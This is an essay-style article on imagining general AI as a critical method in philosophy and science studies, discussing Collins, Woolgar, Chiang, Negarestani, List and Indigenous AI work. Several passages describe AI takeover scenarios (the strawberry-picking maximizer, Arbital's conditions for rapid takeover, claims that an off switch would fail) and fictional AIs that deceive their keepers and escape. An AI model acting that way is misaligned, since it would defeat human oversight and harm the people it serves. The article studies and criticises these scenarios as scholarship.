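# Imagining general AI as a critical method in the humanities and in science and technology studies

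## What the method is and where it came from

Philosophers, humanities scholars and sociologists of science sometimes suppose that a machine has general intelligence and then reason about what would follow. They mostly do this to examine something that already exists, such as an institution, a concept or a habit of thinking about technology, rather than to make predictions about the machine. The practice has no agreed name or founding text. It grew out of philosophical thought experiments, science fiction and a 1980s debate in which sociologists and their opponents used computers to argue about what human beings are.

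The sociologist Harry Collins (2024) gives a short example in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Many people think that language models, the programs behind chatbots, go wrong because they are not conscious. Collins imagines a newborn who is fully conscious, can miraculously read, and starts life as a language model does, with the whole internet and nobody to say what to read. In effect this is a machine with everything a human mind has except an upbringing. Collins thinks it would form no stable picture of the world because it lacks a family that calls the rattle a rattle every time, so consciousness can't be what makes the difference. Nobody can run this experiment, and a reader may doubt the result, but imagining it draws attention to how much of ordinary upbringing consists of keeping things out.

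### The terms

General AI, or AGI, means an AI system that someone imagines or describes as able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ, and choosing one is partly a choice of values. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, reports two that are in use. One requires only that a system solve different problems without training on data from each domain, while the other requires it to match or surpass people at reasoning, learning, planning and creativity across a wide range of tasks. A system could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

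Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make science and technology, use them and give them authority. An STS scholar might ask how a laboratory's instrument reading became an accepted fact. The critical humanities cover work in philosophy, literature, history and cultural theory that examines the assumptions and power relations behind what seems natural.

Scholars in both fields also look for sociotechnical imaginaries and technological determinism. A sociotechnical imaginary, a concept STS takes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is a widely shared vision of a future reached through science and technology, with institutions behind it. A government's picture of AGI qualifies once ministries budget for it and schools teach towards it, but a novelist's private picture does not. Technological determinism is the belief that a technology's properties alone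 determine its social effects. The claim "AI will end work" is determinist because it leaves out employers, owners, unions and law. Anyone who imagines a general AI risks determinism from the start, because the natural way to tell the story is to switch on the machine and list the consequences.

### Forecast, thought experiment, fiction, critical scenario

Readers often confuse these four, partly because one text can contain all of them. They fail in different ways.

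| Kind | What the author offers | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A claim that something will happen, ideally with a date and a probability | The date passes without the event, or events over many forecasts don't match the stated probabilities |
| Thought experiment | A claim about a concept or principle, tried out on an imagined case | The conclusion doesn't follow even if the reader grants the case, or the case changes several things at once |
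| Fiction | A story | The story doesn't hold together or doesn't hold the reader; being untrue is no fault |
| Critical scenario | A claim about the present, made through a worked-out situation that does not exist | The account of the present is wrong, or the reader could have seen the point just as well without the scenario |

Chess shows what goes wrong when people confuse the first two. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. The prediction was wrong, but it rested on a claim about people, that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, whereas programs of the time could only work through a branching tree of moves. Computers later won by searching the tree a little further and scoring positions better, which Collins says took everyone by surprise. Their victory showed that a player can beat a grandmaster without taking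 in the board as a whole, but it didn't settle whether grandmasters themselves play that way.

Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, reads the play alongside Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* as a response to the industrial conflicts of the time. Goode also defends "evocative stories" as a way into public debate on a subject most people find abstract. Grba is stricter, arguing that AI in science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid foresight, because its makers shape it as drama for a popular audience. That seems right about evidence, because a film's quality as drama gives no reason to believe its picture of the future, even if that picture happens to be correct.

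The four kinds differ in the standards their authors agree to be held to, not in how much is made up. Belsunces points out in *Sociotechnical Fictions* that even scientific hypotheses are partly fictional, since researchers build them from imagination and then hold them to objective constraints.

*Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (Portella 2026) offers an example of a critical scenario. Decades of films have trained audiences to watch for the moment when the robot becomes self-aware. Portella asks instead what happens if algorithms take over "without ever waking up", because officials and companies have put flawed, unconscious systems in charge of an already technocratic society. Since the danger in this scenario doesn't depend on self-awareness, it directs the reader's attention to systems that already exist, such as software that sorts job applications or assists judges.

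Portella also asserts that current models cannot reason in any meaningful sense, which is a poor description of AI in 2026. This mistake probably doesn't invalidate the scenario. An official has more reason to hand decisions to a capable system than to a bad one, so the worry about delegation still holds and may even be stronger. But Portella's picture of a *botched* takeover, "hell on autopilot", depends on the systems being worse than they are.

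### Woolgar and the sociologists' axiom

Philosophers used the method first. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game of typed conversation. Thirty years later John Searle imagined a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Both cases concern a single mind or a single room, and sociologists later extended the question to groups.

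Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist of science, published *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) during the boom in expert systems, which were programs built from rules that engineers had drawn out of human specialists. Woolgar surveyed how people talked about such systems. He found a narrow idea of what sociologists were competent to study, a heavy rhetoric of progress, and wide disagreement about what the technology could actually do. The talk depended on a few sharp oppositions and on the looseness of the words "intelligence" and "expertise", which speakers could stretch or tighten as they liked. (Chess is the familiar case. It stood for intelligence until programs played it well.)

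A sociologist could accept all this and study the effects of AI on employment, for example. Woolgar thought that one of the more important options was to use AI to reassess what he called the central axiom of sociology, that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour. If sociologists explain people by their social life but refuse to do the same for machines, they need a reason, and "because they are machines" only repeats the axiom. The argument requires only that an intelligent machine be plausible enough for the refusal to start to look like a habit, not that one exist. For that reason, Woolgar's article is an early and clear case of the method, though it questions the axiom without showing that it is false.

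### Slezak and the discovery programs

Four years later the philosopher Peter Slezak used computers to argue against the "strong programme" in the sociology of scientific knowledge, which David Bloor had set out in the 1970s. Bloor wanted sociologists to explain true beliefs by the same kinds of cause as false ones. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* describes Collins's radical version, in which the sociologist should proceed as though the natural world had no effect on what scientists perceive. Against both, Slezak argued that if scientific knowledge always has social causes, a device with no social life cannot produce any. Programs had already produced some, he said, so the claim was false.

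The programs were BACON and its relatives. In *Computerized Creativity*, Thagard lists laws they had "discovered" (his quotation marks), including Boyle's, Ohm's, Kepler's, Coulomb's and Snell's. BACON used simple rules of thumb. It tried dividing one quantity by another when both rose together and multiplying them when one rose as the other fell, and it stopped when the result was constant.

Kepler's third law shows the procedure. BACON starts with each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. Both rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. With the Earth's distance and year as units, Jupiter has D = 5.2 and P = 11.86, and 5.2³ and 11.86² both come to about 141.

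Herbert Simon, one of the designers, maintained that such programs started from essentially the same initial conditions as the human discoverers and made the same discoveries. Slezak's refutation rests on that premise, which the sociologists disputed. *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (Collins, 1989) was one of several replies, and a University of Cambridge reading list on the debate also names Bloor, Augustine Brannigan, Steve Fuller and Ronald Giere. The sociological case rests on what people did before and after the program ran. They had already decided to measure distance from the sun, a choice that was once controversial, discarded the bad observations, and given the program only two clean columns of figures. When the program found that D³/P² was constant, someone still had to recognise this as a law of nature. Brannigan had argued in 1981 that "discovery" is a status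 that a community confers, and the community had long since credited this one to Kepler.

A later Dutch study, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen* ("Promises and disappointments of artificial intelligence for scientific discoveries"), distinguishes two aims of BACON. One was to explain how natural philosophers had actually arrived at their laws, and the other was to reconstruct old discoveries and make new ones. Finding a law in tidy numbers serves the second aim, but Slezak needed something closer to the first.

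Many of us would expect a people cut off from the rest of the world to discover the law of the lever eventually, though nobody would expect them to come up with English. Sociologists of scientific knowledge held that science is much more like a dialect than we suppose. A machine that rediscovered physics in isolation would be strong evidence against them, but BACON was never isolated, because the data it was given already carried society's influence. So Slezak's refutation fails as it stands. But if any human contribution makes the result social, then no machine that humans build could ever count against the sociologists, and their claim isn't much of an empirical one if nothing could count against it.

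*Automating Science*, by King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, describes a later machine, Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. Adam's results were new, so the complaint about replaying Kepler does not apply to it. But King and colleagues say that their team could publish those results largely because its human members already had standing in the field, and that Adam was very far from seeking out its own problems. The social part of the work therefore remained, but it now lay in the choice of questions and the credit for results rather than in the data.

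### Collins on what a machine would need

Collins has worked for decades on what a machine would need in order to share human social life. His answer starts from "socialness", a term he defined in 1998 as the capacity to become socially fluent in one or more cultures. People acquire that fluency in stages. A small child in a family learns to speak and learns moral concepts. Collins offers as speculation that the first moral concept is truth, which the child picks up from adults who name the same object the same way each time. School adds writing and some technical ideas, and an apprenticeship or a university adds a specialist's language. A language model starts partway through school. It learns from what every group, including cranks, has put on the internet, with no earlier training in whom to trust. Collins allows that a future system might get an equivalent of early childhood if it could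 understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

Collins was bolder in 2018. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language without being fully embedded in normal human society, and that incremental progress on current techniques would not achieve such embedding. Language models are now fluent without having lived in human society. Collins accepts that they are fluent, and in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) even count this as a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because they think these systems came closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies. This is a plausible partial explanation of why they work. But the thesis becomes very hard to test if a system's success or failure is itself taken to show whether it is embedded.

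Collins and Thorne's best evidence comes from an older study, in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who attacked the standard design of detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they ignored it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was subtly off, and they recognized it as a typical cranky anti-relativity paper. Knowledge like this travels mostly by talk within closed groups, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot, or at present do not, acquire it. If so, models should be least reliable at the frontier of a science, before anyone has written the consensus down.

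Their other test is less persuasive. It uses the Monty Hall problem, the three-door prize puzzle, altered so that the famous answer becomes silly. ChatGPT failed one such version in 2023, but models passed about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new text on the internet or fixes by hand, and rule out better reasoning. They then wrote a fresh version, found that models and people answered it very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up for the same reasons. But better reasoning would explain that improvement just as well.

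Few sociologists have followed Collins in asking how to build AI. In *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models*, Agirdag complains that social theorists already had relevant ideas, such as those on nonhuman agency and self-referential communication, but rarely brought them to the people designing the systems.

### Why look ahead at all

In the 2000s the quarrel was over the value of speculating about nanotechnology. Engineers and futurists had promised machines that would assemble matter atom by atom, and some ethicists went straight to the moral problems of radically enhanced humans. Lawmakers took such ideas seriously enough that the US nanotechnology act of 2003 directed the government's research programme to consider, among other societal concerns, the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity. Critics thought that ethicists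 were giving scarce attention to fantasies. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann charged them with sliding from an "if" about a possible technology to a "then" that demanded a response now.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a reason to think about a technology's effects in advance. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it has become part of industries, habits and laws, and changing it is difficult and expensive. His example was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes had become obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

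People often cite this dilemma in support of scenarios, and it does support them up to a point, because a scenario takes little effort and lets people think about a technology's effects while the technology is still easy to change. Collingridge, however, doubted that anyone would get much better at foresight, and wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies and policies that they could reverse if they proved wrong. The dilemma is a reason to think about possible effects early, but it doesn't make any particular prediction more credible.

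### AI in late 2026

General AI has moved past the early end of that timeline. As of December 2026, AI systems write fluent prose and working software. They also work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. More than a billion people use them. They still fail, and *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts their failures into 13 kinds, from lapses in reflexivity to simple technical mistakes. Methods for monitoring the systems and keeping them to their developers' intentions remain imperfect.

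Some things the older literature had to suppose are therefore now facts. Slezak had to argue over whether BACON had really discovered anything, but nobody needs to argue over whether a new proof of a famous conjecture is a discovery. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so fully on procedure that working through set puzzles takes only time and money, not creativity. Mathematics does have an unusually fixed test of a right answer, but few mathematicians would have called the Riemann hypothesis a set puzzle that needed only more hours of work. Either hypernormal science has to include problems that call for invention, or machines can now contribute to science beyond it. A scenario that opens with a machine proving a great theorem now describes a recent event, so its author has to suppose something further, perhaps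 a machine whose opinion of an unknown professor's paper the physicists would take seriously.

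## Deciding what the scenario is for

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, until it destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Musk meant this as a warning about AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later used the same story in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) to describe companies that already existed. Musk's warning matters only if a machine could get from picking strawberries to controlling the planet. Chiang's comparison works even if the machine is implausible, as long as companies behave like it.

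An author therefore has to decide what a scenario is for before filling in the details. Most scenarios of this kind serve at least one of four purposes.

| Purpose | What the scenario can support | How plausible it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Making a present institution look strange | A claim about that institution | The machine can be absurd, but the account of the institution must be accurate |
| Testing a concept | A claim about what the concept requires or allows | The case must be coherent, even if nobody could build it |
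| Finding harms early | A claim that a harm could happen and deserves some preparation now | Each step from present conditions to the harm must be credible |
| Opening alternatives | A claim that present arrangements are not the only possible ones | Readers must be able to see how people would live in the alternative, though the route there can stay sketchy |

Trouble usually starts when an author meets the standard in one row and then draws the conclusion from another.

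### Making a company look strange

Chiang asks why the strawberry story frightens technologists when most people find it absurd. He suggests that they already work among companies that behave like the AI in the story. A start-up aims to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and gain a monopoly, and it gives little thought to the damage it does. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

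Chiang then argues that the imagined AI lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognize one's own condition. It can solve problems that no human can, yet it never stops to ask whether its plan is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Chiang used to find this odd, until he realized that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it and learn to let the market decide what counts as good. The AI and the corporations also face little outside restraint. The people who tell the strawberry story insist that an off switch wouldn't work, and in Chiang's account regulators have mostly left internet companies alone.

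The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote a hostile reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), but accepted one part of the comparison, that companies and the imagined machine both push relentlessly towards one goal and ignore the rest of what people value. Facebook's employees know that its users enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This is a better account than Chiang's of how an organization full of sensible people can act senselessly.

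Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, goes through the differences. A company can far outdo any individual at work that divides well among many people, such as designing an airliner. It gains much less when the work doesn't divide. Garry Kasparov once played a chess game against "the World", a crowd of people who voted on each move, and won. A company also thinks no faster than its staff, and its strategy is often worse than its cleverest employee could have devised. Its directors worry about going to prison on their own account, whatever the crime would do for profits. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would balk at being turned into paper clips. (Paper clips are the product in the best-known version of the story.)

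Most of these differences don't weaken Chiang's claims about companies, since a firm can do plenty of harm while thinking slowly. But the point about directors matters, because law and public opinion influence a company through the people in charge of it, and the strawberry machine has nobody in charge. Chiang calls the internet "almost entirely unregulated", but six months earlier the European Commission had fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

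His remedy is also odd. He argues that capitalism doesn't reward insight, then asks companies to show some. If he is right about the rewards, a company that did so would lose ground to competitors that didn't. His diagnosis therefore supports regulation much better than it supports asking companies to change voluntarily.

Chiang's more serious mistake is to draw a conclusion about AI as well. He thinks the technologists are sincere, but that their fear reflects their own attitudes and not a real threat. Alexander replies that a resemblance can't show this. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. Explaining a theory by its author's habits is also too easy. One could say that Watson and Crick, who worked closely as a pair, imagined a molecule of two intertwined strands because they were thinking of themselves. Alexander also traces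 the fear to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, rather than to Silicon Valley billionaires.

A commenter on Alexander's post, komponisto, answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and that his argument has no bearing on the danger of AI. That is true of the good argument in the essay, though Chiang also dismissed the danger. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* even uses the same analogy to reassure people. It concedes that corporations are sociopaths but argues that they have also been a great force for good, so we needn't expect a nightmare from machines with goals of their own. Writers have used the comparison both to alarm us about companies and to reassure us about machines, so it isn't evidence of how the machines will behave.

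Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth* makes a comparison related to Chiang's without imagining general AI. It calls markets and bureaucracies the older cousins of language models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they explain the likeness. A price summarizes everything that went into making a product, an official statistic summarizes a complicated population, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. All three leave out most of the detail, and people who fit the summary badly can suffer for it. This comparison is more exact than Chiang's because it names a shared mechanism. But only Chiang's version leads the reader to condemn a machine's conduct first and then recognize it as conduct that most of us put up with from companies every day.

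By 2023 Chiang had changed the scenario. In a New Yorker essay that Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) quotes, the danger is "A.I.-supercharged corporations" that destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholder value. Companies now own the machine he had earlier compared them to. *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, the transcript of a video by Robert Miles, deliberately leaves out companies that use AI because they complicate the comparison. Such companies are now the norm, though, and including them turns Chiang's scenario from a reflection on companies into a warning about them. A reader may ask which companies he means and what AI will let them do that they couldn't do before.

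### Testing what a mind requires

Reza Negarestani is an Iranian philosopher who trained as an engineer. His *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) builds an imaginary automaton in stages to find out what a thing needs to have a mind. He explains the method in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*. A toy model is a deliberately simplified model that makes background assumptions explicit so that one can tinker with them. A big toy model has room for several theories at once, which for general AI would include physics, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, developmental psychology, linguistics and computer science. The model has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be buildable.

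Above all, Negarestani wants to make explicit what we assume about whether general AI should mirror human beings. He says the answer depends on what we mean by human. It is no if we mean a particular body and way of experiencing the world. But if we mean abilities such as revising oneself, judging what is valuable, acting on objective knowledge and negotiating with others, a general AI must have them too, however differently it is built. He rejects the idea, which he calls hard parochialism, that enough simple intelligent behaviours will add up to general intelligence. Copying human abilities isn't sufficient either, because we may also copy accidents of human experience without noticing.

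Our sense of time may be an accident of this kind. We experience time as flowing in one direction, and we could easily write that into the definition of a mind. According to the contents list on Sequence Press' page, *Intelligence and Spirit* interrupts the automaton's story with a chapter that draws on the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann to examine how much of this experience is bias.

The automaton starts with a body and sensors in a toy universe. Negarestani first gives it a way of combining impressions, based on Kant's account of how a mind takes impressions in, holds them together and recognizes what they are impressions of. It then gets a point of view in space, followed by an awareness of time and a memory, and then language and other speakers. In a review, Triple Ampersand (2019) mentions diagrams showing the automaton with its doting adult guardians. At this stage it is a CHILD, an acronym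 for "concept-having intelligence of low degree" that Negarestani takes from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg.

In a conversation, Negarestani and the book's editor, Mackay, use the judgment that something is blue to explain why a general AI would need language. Anyone who makes this judgment is also committed to saying that the thing has a colour and that it isn't red. A sensor that lights up in front of blue objects has no such commitments. On this view, the sensor detects blue without having the concept of blue. To have the concept, it would need to make many connected inferences in a language it shares with others. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, a review on an online forum, makes the more general claim that language is a means of having and storing thoughts as well as communicating them.

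The automaton is named Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned an artificial language and, near a fire, signed for a stick and a marshmallow. In the end, Kanzi the automaton toasts a marshmallow over a fire it has made for itself. Moynihan (2019), in the sympathetic review *The Child is the Parent of the Geist*, treats this as the climax of a story about growing up. Kant had defined enlightenment as humanity's passage from childhood to responsibility, and Kanzi repeats it in miniature. Moynihan concludes that having a mind means being answerable for one's judgments, so intelligence is the power to be correct and not just power.

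Moynihan then applies this to the machines that people fear. He argues that fears of a machine that maximizes paper clips follow inevitably from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at choosing means to ends. In Negarestani's sense, intelligence always involves making something better, which a paper-clip maximizer doesn't do.

This may well be a better account of intelligence, but a strawberry picker that we refuse to call intelligent can still cover the planet in strawberries. Testing a concept for coherence can show what deserves the name, but not what engineers will build or what it will do. Chiang makes a similar slip when he writes that a superintelligent AI *ought* to realize that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. Perhaps it ought to, but he gives no reason to think it would.

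Other critics object to the method. *The philosophical disability of reason*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, argues against treating the mind as primarily the exercise of functions. On that view, we can expect to find an algorithm for forming concepts, and then for perception and intentionality (the way a thought is about something). The essay also faults Negarestani for blaming modern continental philosophy for its doubt, when doubt is what created philosophy. The first objection points to a real weakness in the book's method. Negarestani simply stipulates that Kanzi has a memory. Describing what memory does for a mind is useful, but it doesn't show that a mechanism doing the same job would remember anything. The book can therefore explain what would count as a machine mind, but it can't establish whether one is possible. Negarestani acknowledges to Mackay that how to produce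 conceptual behaviour artificially is still an open question, though he believes it can be done.

A follower of Nick Land could object from the opposite side that an automaton with guardians and a marshmallow is a human child in disguise. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, contrasts the book with the philosophy of Land, who influenced Negarestani's first book. Land attacks human-centred thinking by confronting readers with an extinction that our concepts of reason can't reach beyond.

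Language models cast doubt on the order of the stages, because they became fluent by starting with text, with no sensors and no position in any universe. A coherent story can show that one route to language makes sense without showing that it is the only one. Negarestani could reply that the models borrow from a community of speakers who had bodies and points of view, much as Collins says that they borrow from human society. It is harder to defend his claim to Mackay that piling up learning algorithms can't produce systematic ways of appraising and revising one's claims. AI systems now find and correct errors in their own proofs. Anyone who says that this isn't really revision needs to explain what is missing, and Negarestani's toy model might help them do so.

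### Why films make poor warnings

An impossible machine can be used to test a concept but is no use in a warning, and most of the general AIs that people know come from films. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that we misread these portrayals. Like Grba, Hermann starts from the view that films are drama, not foresight. Drama needs characters, so films turn AI into a person or an all-powerful ruler, whatever the technology can do.

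In *Ex Machina* (2015), for example, a technology tycoon builds a robot, Ava, and brings in an employee to test how human she seems. She makes the employee fall in love with her, fools both men and escapes. The plot works only if the audience half forgets that she is a robot, which is why an actress plays her. Critics disagree about whether the film exposes sexism or repeats it, but many agree that its subject is men's treatment of women. Hermann reads other films in the same way. In *I, Robot*, a computer that takes control of humanity for its own good stands for utilitarian thinking that ignores individuals. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can stand for organizations that never admit a fault and blame "human error". People who take these machines literally will worry about robots with a will of their own, and may overlook the companies and governments that already use software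 to score and watch them.

Hermann's best examples come from films meant to inform. In *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about whether machines could be conscious, a child actor plays an AI that tries to get its keeper to let it out. Casting a person makes sense in a thriller, but in a documentary it prejudges the question, because viewers see a child who wants to leave. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) also opposes literal readings and sees Spielberg's *A.I.* as a film about a corporation that keeps telling fairy tales about its robots while the seas rise.

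It is less clear how much films mislead people. Hermann cites a House of Lords committee, which thought that non-specialists could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, and a German survey in which the Terminator came out as both the best-known and the most influential fictional AI. The survey shows which films people remember, but it doesn't establish what they believe about real machines.

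Hermann's argument also has a gap, because the fact that a film needed an autonomous machine for its plot doesn't show that such machines are impossible. The claim that the real risks are not about autonomous machines has to rest on evidence about machines, not films. In 2021 most specialists would have agreed with Hermann's claim. Almost all the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that superintelligence belonged to fiction, and most regarded AI as narrow. But today AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and whether one might pursue a goal that nobody intended is a practical question for the people who build them.

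Fiction can still help researchers choose what to study. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, held interviews and a workshop and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works to find themes for near-future policy. Even a story about something impossible can help. *Embodiment in 18th Century Depictions of Human-Machine Co-Creativity* discusses a novel by Dorothy Kilner about a hackney coach that sees and hears without sense organs. Readers couldn't learn from the novel how to build such a coach, but they can imagine living with one, and researchers may then see which problems deserve their time.

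### Finding a harm early

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, but nobody seemed to bear legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List (2021) uses the case in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* to look for a similar problem with AI before it becomes common.

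List argues that a company is an agent in its own right, because it acts on something like beliefs and goals, and economists can't explain what firms do without treating them this way. In a sense, a company is already an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. (Farrell and Shalizi disagree, and say that nothing in a market or a bureaucracy deserves to be called intention.) The law struggled with the ferry company because it looked only for guilty individuals. If an AI system is also an agent distinct from the people around it, the law may struggle again.

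List adopts a definition of a "responsibility gap" from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something we don't hold responsible performs an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system harms a patient. We can blame people for how they designed, authorized or operated it. But if they were all careful, and the system was complex enough to do something none of them expected, then nobody is to blame for a harm that we would normally blame someone for.

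This is a good warning because it stays so close to what already happens. Hospitals use diagnostic software, complex software surprises its makers, and courts have failed to place the blame for an organization's failure. Its weak point is the assumption that everybody was careful. Installing a system known to be unpredictable, in a place where mistakes kill people, may itself be careless, and List agrees that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse the makers. So the gap is probably narrower than it looks. The comparison with the ferry company also fails on penalties, because a court can fine a company or take away its licence, but a diagnostic system has no money to lose.

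List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, calls the first condition too onerous, because it would be hard to meet and there are many other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a liability agreement can fill the gap only by relying on ideas about group responsibility that need their own justification. A scenario does seem like weak grounds for keeping useful software out of hospitals. List's shows that harm could come about in this way, but not how often it would. That is enough to justify a modest precaution, such as settling in advance who pays.

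List was writing about systems well short of general AI. To extend the scenario, an author could change one thing and let the system take on tasks that nobody had in mind when the hospital approved it. The gap then widens, because it becomes harder to say what the designers should have foreseen, and the steps are still short. (A techno-moral scenario would also let people's moral views change along the way, so that a later public might see nothing odd in suing a machine.)

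Musk's strawberry story needs much more to happen. The machine has to improve itself, acquire the means to take over farmland and cities, and do all this before anyone stops it. Arbital lists conditions that would make this easier, including much faster thought, perfectly cooperative copies of itself and a lead over rival systems that grows quickly. Each is a claim about computers that evidence could support or undermine. A reader deciding whether to accept the story *as a warning* has to assess these claims, and how much the machine resembles Facebook has no bearing on them.

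### Opening alternatives

A scenario can also describe something its author would like, or at least wants people to consider. The British sociologist Ruth Levitas gives a procedure for this in *Utopia as Method* (2013). She sees a utopia as an expression of desire for a better way of living, which people can examine and argue about, rather than as a blueprint. Her method has three parts. The "archaeological" part is to uncover the picture of a good society implicit in a policy or a promise. The "ontological" part is to ask what sort of people would live in such a society and what would make their lives go well. The "architectural" part is to set out the institutions of an alternative, for others to criticize.

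The promise that general AI will free everyone from work can serve as an example. Digging into it reveals an implied society in which people still have incomes, with no explanation of where the money comes from or who owns the machines. The ontological question is what people in that society would be proud of, and whether they would miss being needed. An architect might then propose that towns own the systems and share the proceeds, with shorter hours for everyone instead of no work for some. Nobody has to think this likely, but the proposal isn't finished until readers can see how an ordinary week would go.

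Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science and feminism, works more loosely. She uses the term "speculative fabulation" for telling stories about possible worlds as a way of thinking, without a plan to carry out. *Postphenomenological Study* draws on Haraway to describe science fiction as an experiment in making worlds and a way to explore how to be "response-able", or able to respond to others. The best-known example is "The Camille Stories", the last chapter of *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), which follows five generations from 2025 to 2425. Each child has at least three parents, and each Camille shares a life, and some genes, with monarch butterflies. The human population falls from eight billion to three billion. The story has no general AI, but it is relevant because it treats kinship with something nonhuman as work that takes generations, not as a discovery that the nonhuman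 is conscious.

The fall in population is the hardest part of the story to accept. Nobody is forced to have children or to go without them, but Haraway says little about how free choices would add up to five billion fewer people. The feminist writer Sophie Lewis attacked the book's treatment of population in 2017. The complaint is fair even though the story isn't a forecast, because readers can't judge whether the alternative is desirable unless they can see how people manage without coercion.

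The Indigenous Protocol and AI group, which grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019, applied the idea of kinship to machines. Jason Edward Lewis edited its position paper in 2020. In an earlier essay, Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite had drawn on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions, in which people have obligations to nonhuman relations. They asked what would follow if AI became one of those relations rather than a tool or a rival.

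Kite's contribution to the position paper is a practical example of this idea. In Lakota thought, stones can be persons of a kind, and computers are made largely of mined materials. A relationship with a computer therefore begins at the mine, long before anyone wonders whether the software is conscious. Kite uses the steps of building a sweat lodge, a structure for ceremonies, as a pattern for building a computer. The builders have to consider who the work will affect and where the materials come from. They also remain responsible for the device after people stop using it, so they should make it easy to repair and reuse. Kite's scenario is about what the makers of a machine owe to everyone else involved, while most scenarios about general AI are about what we would owe the machine or what it would do to us.

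A reader doesn't have to share Lakota beliefs to learn something from this. Communities already live by obligations of this sort, so the scenario has a kind of support that Haraway's butterflies lack. The group also avoids speaking for all Indigenous peoples, and its guidelines start from particular places and communities. (What outsiders may borrow, and who gets to do the imagining, is a separate dispute.)

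Treating a machine as a relation makes sense when the community around it decides how to build it and what data it uses, and the group's guidelines call for that kind of control. But when a distant company owns a chatbot that users come to see as family, the company gains loyal customers and owes them nothing new in return. The materials are also a problem, because the metals and parts in a modern chip come from many countries, and no single builder could consult everyone affected. A community could start with a small system of its own, but the scenario doesn't yet include a way to hold the companies that make the largest systems to the same obligations.

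## Choosing what the imagined AI can do

Once a writer knows what a scenario is for, they need to specify what the machine can do, because "suppose we had AGI" leaves that open. Two writers might both put a general AI into a hospital. One pictures a system that answers doctors' questions well, costs about as much per hour as a specialist and makes a serious mistake every week or so. The other pictures thousands of copies that cost almost nothing, rarely need correcting and can order drugs without asking. Both systems could count as AGI under some definition, but the first writer would be examining who checks the machine's work, while the second would be examining whether anyone still can. If they disagree about what AGI would do to medicine, it is probably because they made different assumptions about the system and didn't write them down.

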